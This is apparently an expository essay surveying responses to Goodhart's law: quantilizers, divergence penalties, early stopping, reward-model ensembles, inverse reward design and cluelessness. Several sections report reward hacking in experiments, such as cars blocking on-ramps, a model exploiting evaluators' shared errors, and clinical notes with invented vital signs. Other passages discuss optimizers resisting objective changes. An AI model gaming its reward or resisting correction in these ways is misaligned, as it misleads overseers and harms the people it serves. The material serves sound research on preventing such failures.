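For the proof, let z and ẑ be the target and proxy scores, rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The difference e = ẑ − rz is the part of the proxy that doesn't come from the target. Under the reference policy, e has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². Under the new policy, its average is

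Σ μ(x)e(x) = Σ (μ(x) − μ₀(x))e(x) = Σ [(μ(x) − μ₀(x))/√μ₀(x)] · [√μ₀(x) e(x)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this is at most the square root of the sum of the squared first factors times the square root of the sum of the squared second factors. These square roots are √χ² and √(1 − r²), so the average of e is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). That average also equals the proxy gain minus r times the target gain, and rearranging gives the bound.

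If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the proxy gain has to exceed 0.6 before the bound guarantees any improvement in the target. Applying the same inequality to ẑ shows that the proxy gain can't exceed √χ², which is 1 here, so the largest improvement the bound can guarantee is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If r is 0.3 and χ² is still 1, the proxy gain has to exceed about 0.95, and its maximum is still 1.

For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and his colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both the proxy and the target, but the bound is never above zero. A decision-maker who relied on the bound would stay with the reference policy and miss the improvement. The bound also covers only policies that do things the reference policy sometimes does.

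### Experiments with penalties

They tested the penalty on five simulated tasks. In one, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The target is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated when people drive normally. When they optimized the proxy without limit, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps were stuck.

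Another task was to set lockdown rules in a pandemic, using a proxy that left out the political downsides of some decisions. The third was to give insulin to diabetic patients, using a proxy that gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to their health. The fourth was to train a language model, with a small model of human preferences as the proxy and a larger one as the target. The last was set in a toy world where a robot waters tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the plants look watered from there.

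The figures are target rewards, so higher is better. Those for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
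| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not given |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty gave worse results than the reference policy every time, while optimizing it with the chi-squared penalty gave better results. The insulin task shows why it matters to penalize changes in situations as well as in actions. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the actions, but it eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The distinction doesn't matter for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because the reply doesn't lead to further situations.

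For traffic and insulin, the penalized policy achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the target itself. For the pandemic it achieved only about 11%, so a safe penalty can give up most of the available improvement. The table also somewhat overstates the performance of every kind of penalty, because the researchers tried several strengths of each and reported the one with the highest target reward, which someone who can't measure the target couldn't do. But they also derive a strength from the theory, and they found that the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions alone.

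### The worst case for a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replaced the bound with the exact worst case. They considered every target that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and looked for the policy that does best against the least favourable one. If the proxy gain is G, the lowest possible target gain is

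rG − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

The standardized target is r times the standardized proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a quantity that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. In the worst case, this quantity falls by √(χ² − G²) under the new policy, because the change in the proxy already accounts for G² of the divergence.

The two formulas can be compared for a quantilizer that makes a single choice, for which χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and proxy scores are normally distributed under the reference policy.

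| Fraction q | Proxy gain | Target gain if proxy and target are jointly normal | Guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.40 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.13 | −4.13 | −3.62 |

In the well-behaved case, the target keeps rising as the quantilizer becomes more selective. The guarantee disappears at about the top 10%, even with a correlation as high as 0.8. How far to optimize therefore depends heavily on whether the decision-maker expects ordinary errors or wants protection from the worst possible ones.

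Both formulas change sign at the same point, when the proxy gain equals √((1 − r²)χ²). The exact version therefore guarantees improvement for the same policies as the earlier bound, but it gives a better idea of how much could go wrong. Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize the worst case in five environments, and got better worst-case rewards than with the earlier method. Since they were training for that, it is more impressive that average rewards were also higher, and varied less, over a wide range of correlations. However, the correlation puts no limit on the target in situations that the reference policy never reaches, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad.

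### Early stopping

Training usually improves a policy in small steps, so another way to limit optimization pressure is to stop partway. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to work out when to stop. Like Skalse and colleagues, they represent policies as points in a space. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest.

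A training process that follows the steepest path starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90° from the target's direction, the target rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and turns to run along it. The proxy still rises, though more slowly, but the target falls if the path is now more than 90° from the target's direction. The path turns again at each further face it hits.

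For example, suppose each policy is a point in a flat, fenced field. The proxy rises fastest due east, and the target rises fastest 60° north of east. Each step due east raises the proxy by 1 and the target by cos 60°, or 0.5. If a fence turns the optimization path to 20° south of east, each step raises the proxy by 0.94 and the target by 0.17. If the next fence turns the path to 45° south of east, each step still raises the proxy by 0.71 but lowers the target by 0.26. The target starts to fall once the path is more than 30° south of east, which is when the proxy's rise per step drops below cos 30°, or 0.87.

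In general, if the angle between the proxy and the target is at most θ, one should stop optimizing when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its original rate. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if this rate only declines, stopping there gives the best worst case of any point on the path, over all targets within that angle. A correlation r is also the cosine of an angle, so sin θ plays the same role here as √(1 − r²) does in the bound on the target gain.

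They tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and a cliff edge, with 30,400 combinations of settings and proxies. Without early stopping, the target rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other four fifths of cases, full optimization reached the best point on the path, so stopping early could only reduce the reward. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the result can be as bad as without early stopping.

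### Stopping when things get worse

Neth calls an informal version that doesn't require any angles "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, pursue it, and stop if things start to get worse. This assumes they can tell whether the target is rising or falling even when they can't measure it. In his example of happiness and beauty, someone who starts with 3 units of each would spend the unused budget on happiness and then stop, very near the best possible state. In other cases, the target may fall from the start, so the method doesn't guarantee any improvement.

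Neth admits that a decline may be hard to see, or may appear only after a delay. A delay can do a lot of harm because the trade-offs get steeper. If the person in the example doesn't notice the loss of beauty until happiness reaches 4.2, only 0.7 units of beauty remain, and the total has fallen from 6.58 to 4.90. A decline can also have other causes. A natural disaster might make things worse while pursuing the proxy is still doing good, and stopping would then add to the loss. Where similar places that didn't pursue the proxy exist, comparing against them would help to tell these causes apart.

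Neth thinks the method is plausible for public policy, although laws or institutions may require officials to carry on after they notice a problem. With an AI system, the method also depends on the system letting people switch it off. He argues that ensuring this is probably easier than designing the ideal proxy for every state of the world.

### Who sets the limit

With quantilizers and penalties, the decision-maker sets the limit in advance, so nobody has to notice a decline. But the limit is only as good as the trusted distribution it is based on, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such distributions come from. The usual answer is human behaviour, which has a long record and has not been catastrophic so far. This is reasonable for ordinary tasks, but a rate of harm that is tolerable for one trader may not be tolerable for a program that makes a thousand trades. If each trade has a 0.001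 chance of causing a crash, a program that imitates people perfectly would still cause one crash on average. The program also has to work from an estimate of what people would do. If the estimate makes dangerous plans twice as common as they are, the bound on harm doubles.

Staying near human behaviour also limits how much good an agent can do, because a quantilizer's cap applies to excellent plans as well as dangerous ones. If people come up with a particular cure once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer proposes it at most once in 10,000, however high its score. Karwowski and colleagues accept that early stopping is most useful when avoiding a Goodhart failure is essential. If people would notice a mistake soon and could easily reverse it, giving up 10% to 44% of the reward to avoid it seems too much.

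Even with a good reference, someone has to choose q. *Embedded Agency* describes it as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, but also raises the risk until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Because only the improvement is visible, it would be tempting to keep turning. A quantilizer that improves itself or builds other agents also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem, although drawing N options and taking the best is an easy approximation.

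One answer to the worry about choosing q is to calculate it from the harm one is willing to accept. If H is 0.001 and the limit is 0.05, q should be at least 0.001/0.05, or 0.02. H is easier to estimate than the harm a maximizer would do, because people can study ordinary plans without carrying out extreme ones. But estimating rare harms still takes a lot of data. Someone who examines 3,000 plans and finds no dangerous ones can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in a thousand are dangerous, and even that assumes they can recognize a dangerous plan on sight.

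## The view that the proxy should be revised as one goes

The fifth view is that people should correct the proxy as they use it, so that the region where it is valid grows or moves with the search. Correcting it requires new information about the target, and proposals differ in where they get that information and how much they need.

### Switching the features in the proxy

The theorem that an optimizer drives omitted features to their minimum assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider what happens if people replace the proxy at regular intervals. They define the *sensitivity* of feature i as

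(∂u/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ)

A feature's sensitivity is the target utility gained from slightly more of it, divided by the resources that increase uses. At each review, people write a proxy that counts only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the optimizer must keep the others at their current levels. Once the optimizer has spent the budget, it can raise the proxy only by moving resources from a feature where they do little good to one where they do more.

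Suppose we add knowledge (z) to happiness (x) and beauty (y), so that the target utility is x + y + z. No feature can fall below zero, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 24. At the start there are 4 units of happiness and 2 each of beauty and knowledge, for a total of 8. Happiness has the lowest sensitivity, because another unit of it uses the most budget. The first proxy trades happiness against beauty, with knowledge held at 2, which gives 3.32 units of each and a total of 8.64. Knowledge is now the lowest of the three, so the next proxy trades happiness against knowledge, which raises the total to 8.94. A third round raises it to 8.98, and the best possible total is 9. An optimizer that kept the first proxy and could reduce knowledge to zero would end at 7.05, below the starting total.

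Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges on the best state if Compactness holds, the target has diminishing or constant returns, and marginal costs don't fall as features increase. Each round raises the target utility, and the process can't settle while two sensitivities differ, because another trade would raise it further. Under these assumptions, a state where all sensitivities are equal is the best one.

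If nobody can stop the optimizer from changing the other features, the guarantee is weaker. The proxy should then include only the most sensitive features, and small steps will raise the target utility as long as the optimizer wastes nothing. A wasteful optimizer might destroy a lot of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, and then the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. The optimizer also has to work slowly enough for people to review the results, and it must not stop them from changing its objective.

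Neth objects that people who could carry out the scheme would have little need for a proxy, because it requires them to measure what the proxy was meant to spare them from measuring. Any feature may enter the proxy at some point, so they have to be able to measure every feature. To work out the sensitivities, they have to know how the target utility changes and to hold constant features they may be unable to observe.

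This is a good objection to the scheme as an algorithm, but a weaker one to the scheme as advice. In the example, someone who moved resources in small steps would only need to know which feature was scarcest and which was most plentiful. A head teacher may know that pupils have plenty of drill and hardly any time to read, without being able to say what an hour of reading is worth. Neth himself accepts that changing the proxy sometimes prevents failure. Revising the proxy doesn't help with a feature that nobody has thought of.

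### Several proxies at once

People can also score options by several proxies and distrust any option on which the proxies disagree. In an early test of this idea, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large model of human preferences as the target. They trained five much smaller reward models (models that predict which answers people prefer) on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers, varying only the random seed. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters.

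They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose one answer scores 9, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another scores 4 from every model. The first has the higher average, 4.2 against 4. But its variance is 5.76, so with λ at 0.5 its combined score is 1.32, while the second answer, with no variance, keeps its score of 4. The second answer also ranks higher by lowest score, 4 against 3.

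Coste and colleagues picked the best of up to 12,500 answers to each question. The answers picked using the combined scores scored up to about 30% higher on the target than those picked using a single model. With the reversed comparisons, they scored up to about 75% higher, although the plain average still led to overoptimization. When Coste and colleagues instead trained a language model on the combined scores, they also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably reduced performance.

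*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the method with a theorem on how quickly averaging several reward models reduces the harm from their errors. But averaging only removes errors that the models don't share, and the five models in the 2023 test all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but when the researchers selected answers that one rated highly, those built on a different pretrained model rated the same answers much lower. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in later training.

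Even so, the whole ensemble shared some errors. Models trained to write good summaries made them too long, while those trained for factual accuracy made them too short. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure when several evaluators were used to train a model on arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' scores kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

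A simple formula shows how little extra judges may add. If J judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and varying the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

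Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates long answers by 2 points, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were 2 points better. Detecting the error requires comparing the scores with an outside measure of quality. If that measure is noisy, its errors look like errors shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact test of correctness and a judge of a different kind.

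### Reading an objective as evidence

The person who wrote the objective is one outside source of information. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a stated objective as evidence about what the person who wrote it wants, given the situations that person had in mind. Armstrong's proposal to maximize an average of possible utility functions needs a probability distribution over them, and inverse reward design is one way to get it.

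In their example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her objective doesn't penalize it, and the robot later meets some. Let w be a possible true reward function, given as a list of weights on features of the robot's route, and let φ be the average features of the routes that Alice's objective produces in the environment she designed it for. Then

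P(w | Alice's objective) ∝ P(w) · exp(κ w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w·φ is how good those routes are according to w, κ is how competent a designer Alice is, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the objectives she could have written. A reward function is therefore likely to be the true one if Alice's objective scores well under it compared with the others she could have written. Her environment had no lava, so her choice of objective is no evidence about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was.

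The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the reward for lava could be anything from −10 to 10, with an average of 0, and crossing it saves two steps, each with a reward of −1. A robot that maximizes expected reward drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible reward functions and score each step by the lowest reward any of them gives it, so lava counts as about −10 and the robot goes around.

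In simulated grids, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the objective literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, it coped by heading for a target that both detected. It did worse when it observed the terrain only through a classifier that sometimes mislabeled lava as the target.

The same caution makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function, the realizability assumption that Demski doubts. Asking the designer further questions can reduce the need for caution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the designer compare reward functions chosen to be as informative as possible, and this did substantially better in new environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write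 a separate objective for each environment and treats all of them as evidence about one true reward. These methods help most if someone thinks to include an environment with lava.

### Labelling options where optimization will go

People can often judge options correctly but have the resources to judge only a few. For example, a hospital might use a cheap automated judge to train a model that writes clinical notes, and pay a physician to check a handful of notes so that it can correct the judge before training. If the hospital picks typical notes for the physician to check, it may miss the rare kind that the judge scores too highly and that training will make common.

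Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs the experts should label. Let π be the model before training, h the true reward and r the judge after correction. They assume that training on r multiplies the probability of each output x by e^(βr(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β is the optimization pressure. If the experts label outputs drawn from a distribution ρ, then

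regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r)

Regret here includes a penalty for moving away from π. The variance measures how much the corrected judge still errs on outputs like the labelled ones. C is the largest factor by which training could make any output more common than it is under ρ, given the rewards the researchers consider possible.

The *envelope* distribution makes C as small as possible. Let π̄(x) be the highest probability that any of the possible trained models gives to output x, and let Z be the sum of π̄(x) over all outputs. The envelope is π̄(x)/Z. For any distribution ρ, the average of π̄(x)/ρ(x) under ρ is Z, so the maximum of this ratio is at least Z. The envelope attains this minimum because its ratio is Z for every output.

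Nobody knows all the possible trained models, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected judge are both close to the current judge. The envelope can then be calculated from a single model, the one that results from training on the uncorrected judge. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the model on the uncorrected judge.
2. Draw outputs from this copy, keeping improbable ones more often than probable ones.
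3. Have experts label the outputs kept, and use the labels to correct the judge.
4. Train the original model on the corrected judge.

Suppose the copy gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and errors in the judge could multiply the odds of either answer by up to e², or about 7.4. The second answer's probability could then be as high as 0.45, and the envelope gives it about 31% of the labels instead of 10%.

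In their experiment with clinical notes, the judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers labelled eight notes and had a language model use the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. They measured quality with another language model instead of physicians.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
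|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented the damage, but quality was only 0.007 higher than before training. A second experiment used trivia questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and training on the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on typical answers, but fell to 2.1% with the same number of labels from the envelope.

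Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove that the envelope can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If K bad outputs together make up a fraction ε of what the model normally produces, and each label corrects only its own output, any method needs roughly K log K labels. The envelope needs about that many, while labelling typical outputs takes about 1/ε times as many. In the trivia experiment, finding all 116 answers took 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the untrained model.

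The method assumes that the judge is close to the truth. This usually can't be checked, as the researchers acknowledge, and the assumption fails in the cases where a judge is most dangerous. The method also requires producing bad outputs so that they can be labeled. This is harmless for a draft that nobody will use, but an agent that acts in the world would need a safe place to try things out.

### When a better estimate is worth its cost

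Labels and tests cost money, so people need to decide how many to buy. The *expected value of information* is the expected utility of choosing after seeing a result, minus that of choosing now:

VOI = E[max EU(a | result)] − max EU(a)

Each maximum is over the options a. The information is worth buying if this exceeds its cost in the same units.

The foundation estimates that programme A is worth 8.8 units and that programme C, the long shot worth 300 if it succeeds, is worth 15. Suppose it gives C a 5% chance of success because it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, and a test would settle which. At 2%, C is worth 6, so the foundation would fund A instead, for 8.8. At 8%, C is worth 24, and the foundation would fund it. The average with the test is 16.4, compared with 15 from funding C without it, so the test is worth up to 1.4 units.

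| Belief about C's chance of success | Accuracy of the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or 8%, equally likely | Always right | 1.4 |
| 2% or 8%, equally likely | Right 90% of the time | 0.5 |
| 2% or 8%, equally likely | Right 80% of the time | 0 |
| 4% or 6%, equally likely | Always right | 0 |
| 2% (nine chances in ten) or 32% (one in ten) | Always right | 2.5 |

A test is worth nothing if no result would change the choice. If the test is right only 80% of the time, a bad result still leaves C with a 3.2% chance of success, worth 9.6, so the foundation would fund C anyway. Testing A is also worthless, because A would be worth only 10 even if it were certain to succeed. A result the foundation can reuse is worth more. If it faced the same choice ten times, with the same chance of success each time, a test worth 1.4 for one choice would be worth 14.

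The same reasoning applies to learning the target utility. Neth compares the effort of finding it with the proxy loss, but people learn the size of that loss only once they have found the target utility. Until then, they have to estimate how likely it is to change their choice and how much they would gain from the change.

The calculation also relies on the probabilities that the test is supposed to improve. C's true chance of success is 2%, so the test would save the foundation a regret of 3, more than twice the value it calculated. Had the foundation been certain that the chance was 5%, it would have calculated a value of zero and skipped the test. Before deciding not to test, it should check how far off its past estimates for long shots were, and use a range at least that wide.

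## The view that the target itself gives out

The first five views assume that a decision-maker has one target utility and one target probability, however hard these are to find. On the sixth view, there may be no such target for a proxy to match outside familiar cases. Several utility functions may fit everything known about a person, and several probabilities may fit the evidence about the world, with nothing to make one of them correct.

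### Values as models of people

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about how an AI system might learn what people want, Charlie Steiner denies that people have a single set of true values. A brain doesn't contain a utility function that a good enough instrument could read. An observer has to infer people's values from what they do and say, and the result depends on how the observer models them. The model has to specify which behaviour counts as a mistake, what to do when someone says different things on different days, and how to extend old preferences to new situations.

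Steiner compares such a model to the ideal gas law, which is useful within its range but is not a complete theory of matter. In ordinary cases, all reasonable models of a person agree. Some trainers gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish the dolphins brought from the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into pieces. Any sensible model of the trainers implies that they wanted a clean pool, so the scheme failed. But suppose someone asks whether it would be good to have their brain scanned into a computer if the scan destroys the brain. Similar people disagree about this, and one person's answer may depend on the order in which they read the arguments. Steiner thinks better evidence may not reveal a true answer here, because there may not be one.

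Demski's doubt about realizability is that the list of hypotheses may leave out the true utility function. This view goes further, because on it there is no true utility function. Neth's weakest balance condition requires only a set of best states, but even that may not exist.

Steiner therefore redescribes Goodhart's law as one model of a person's values diverging from the other reasonable models, rather than a proxy diverging from true values. This affects how one should combine models. Suppose ten models of a diner's tastes all give an ordinary meal 7 out of 10. Nine of them give a strange meal 2, and the tenth gives it 1,000. The strange meal averages 101.8. Someone who thought that one of the ten models was true, and each equally likely, should therefore order it. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic ratings, because such large disagreement indicates that the meal is outside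 the range where the diner's preferences are well defined. The last post in the series, *Goodhart: Endgame*, adds that no indescribably good world is hidden among the states where the models disagree. It argues that the whole idea of human preferences stops making sense there, which Steiner considers bad in itself.

One commenter replied that this makes the problem worse, because arguments about Goodhart's law assume true values in order to show that proxies are dangerous even in the best case, when there is something definite to aim at. Another pointed out that if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is also no fact about whether an AI system serves that person. A third noted that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially when people want a system to invent new technology, so the system may not be able to stay where the models agree.

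Steiner answers that people can compare models with one another, whereas they could never compare a model with true values they didn't know. It should also be easier to hit a broad range of acceptable values than a single point. These are real advantages, but someone still has to decide which models are reasonable and how a rating of 1,000 in one compares with a rating of 2 in another. Steiner calls the comparison an open problem. He wants to settle such questions using people's opinions about how they should be modelled, and accepts the circularity that an observer would need a model to infer those opinions too. Choosing the models isn't obviously easier than finding the target was.

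*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, but proposes a different replacement for the missing target. AI systems would follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and the people affected would negotiate those standards. The standards would give a proxy something definite to match, at least in situations the negotiators thought about.

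### Why divergence should be bad

Even with a definite target, a proxy could diverge from it in a good direction. Armstrong's *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often run together. The first is that maximizing a proxy raises the target less than maximizing the target would, which is true by definition unless the two have the same maximum. The second is that the target eventually falls. That isn't true by definition, because for any target u that falls there is a mirror-image target

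u′ = 2û − u

that rises faster and faster. Suppose the proxy is gross domestic product and u is human flourishing, with invented numbers:

| Proxy, û | Target, u | Mirror-image target, u′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

If all past experience comes from the first two rows, it fits both targets equally well. Yet people expect the middle column, not the last one. Armstrong concludes that they must know something about human values that leads them to expect it.

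Commenters offered other explanations, including that the mirror-image target is more complicated because it amounts to "twice GDP minus human flourishing". Armstrong answered that, given the proxy, either target can be written in terms of the other, so they are almost equally hard to define. He is right about the formula, but the mirror-image target is absurd because nobody wants it, and knowing that means knowing something about human values.

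A better explanation starts from extremal Goodhart failure. Once strong optimization has broken the correlation between the proxy and the target, the target tends to fall back towards its average. We should expect harm only if the average unfamiliar state is worse than the present one. Marklund and colleagues built a similar assumption into their definition of catastrophe, and the assumption is plausible for creatures who need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures.

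Whether optimizing a proxy harms the target also depends on the target's structure. Suppose x and y share a budget of 10 and the proxy is x. If the target is x² + y, switching from an even split to putting the whole budget into x raises the target from 30 to 100, the best possible result. If the target is √x + √y, the same switch lowers it from 4.47 to 3.16. Only the second target has diminishing returns, so the case for expecting Goodhart failures rests partly on whether the target has them, which people can check in a particular situation.

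In Armstrong's example of a good surprise, a person cares about average welfare but maximizes the welfare of whoever is worst off. If the worst-off person's welfare grows without limit, the average must too. But a commenter expected average welfare to fall as the person came to pursue only this proxy. With fixed resources, the last small gain for the worst-off person may greatly reduce everyone else's welfare.

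### Simple and complex cluelessness

Probability raises a similar problem when the consequences are remote. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do then counts among the consequences of helping. There is no reason to think these effects will nearly cancel. If an act had 10,000 later effects, each independently good or bad by one unit, their total would differ from zero by about 80 units on average. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better than walking on.

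Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but walking past her might too, for exactly parallel reasons. If we give the two possibilities equal credence, they cancel out, and the difference in expected value depends only on the foreseeable benefit of helping.

The argument needs some version of the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. If one knows only that a book's cover is a single colour, the probability of red is one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when they are red and nine other named colours. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be true, because ordinary statistical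 reasoning depends on one, and that it clearly applies to exactly matching stories. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

*Complex* cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect one act to have better remote effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. The usual calculation counts the benefit to children whose lives the nets save. But saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, directly and through its effect on birth rates, and the effects of that change may be larger than the benefit counted. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so the principle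 of indifference doesn't apply.

### Two credences and four ways to give

One response is to have *imprecise credences*. The person has a set containing every probability function that the evidence doesn't rule out, instead of a single function. Greaves explores this model without fully endorsing it.

Suppose a donor values the direct benefit of some bednets at 10. The nets' effects on population will be worth either 50 or −50, and the donor considers both 0.4 and 0.6 admissible as the probability that the effects will be good. The nets' expected value is 10 + 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 50 = 0 at 0.4, and 20 at 0.6. The donor could instead pay for nets that protect equally well and have the same effects on population, but whose insecticide irritates the skin, reducing the direct benefit to 9. A third choice is pain relief worth 6, with no effect on population, and a fourth is to divide the money.

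| Option | Expected value at 0.4 | Expected value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0 | 20 |
| Irritating bednets | −1 | 19 |
| Pain relief | 6 | 6 |
| Half to bednets, half to pain relief | 3 | 13 |

The two credences rank bednets and pain relief in opposite orders, but both rank ordinary bednets above irritating ones. They agree about the nets because both kinds have the same unknown effects, which cancel when the nets are compared. So being clueless about an act's total value doesn't mean being clueless about every comparison that involves it.

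Being unable to rank bednets and pain relief is also different from finding them equally good. If they were equally good, improving the pain relief slightly would make it the better choice. Here, raising its value from 6 to 7 still leaves us unable to rank them, since 7 is also between 0 and 20.

Which options the donor may choose depends on the decision rule. A permissive rule forbids an option only if some single alternative is better on every admissible credence. It forbids the irritating nets and allows the other three options. A restrictive rule forbids an option if some alternative is better on even one admissible credence, which here forbids all four. A third rule, which philosophers call supervaluational, permits an option that is best on every admissible credence, forbids one that is best on none, and otherwise leaves the option's status indeterminate. It forbids dividing the money,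 because pain relief is better at 0.4 and bednets are better at 0.6. It leaves the status of bednets and of pain relief indeterminate.

Greaves thinks this last rule best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. Under the permissive rule, the donor would be in the position of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good options, and most people in that position would just pick one. But she doubts that the discomfort means much. Choosing a career, having children and giving up caffeine all involve conflicting reasons with no clear way to weigh them, and most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed.

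The permissive rule still causes problems for anyone who wants to rank charities. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that the rule seems to conflict with many priorities that effective altruists have proposed, because indirect effects are so important and so hard to predict.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni extends the argument to *unawareness*. People can describe many possible outcomes only roughly, and others have never occurred to them, so any small world leaves those out. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he represents an act's value by a range that covers every plausible way of filling in the missing details. One act is better than another only if it has a higher value under all of them.

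DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises. First, to prefer an act for the sake of everyone it might ever affect, one needs grounds for thinking that an idealized version of oneself would give it the higher expected value. Second, someone whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no such grounds either way. Third, our understanding of consequences across the whole future is that coarse. He concludes that impartial concern for everyone never justifies preferring one act to another, although honesty and compassion can still guide people.

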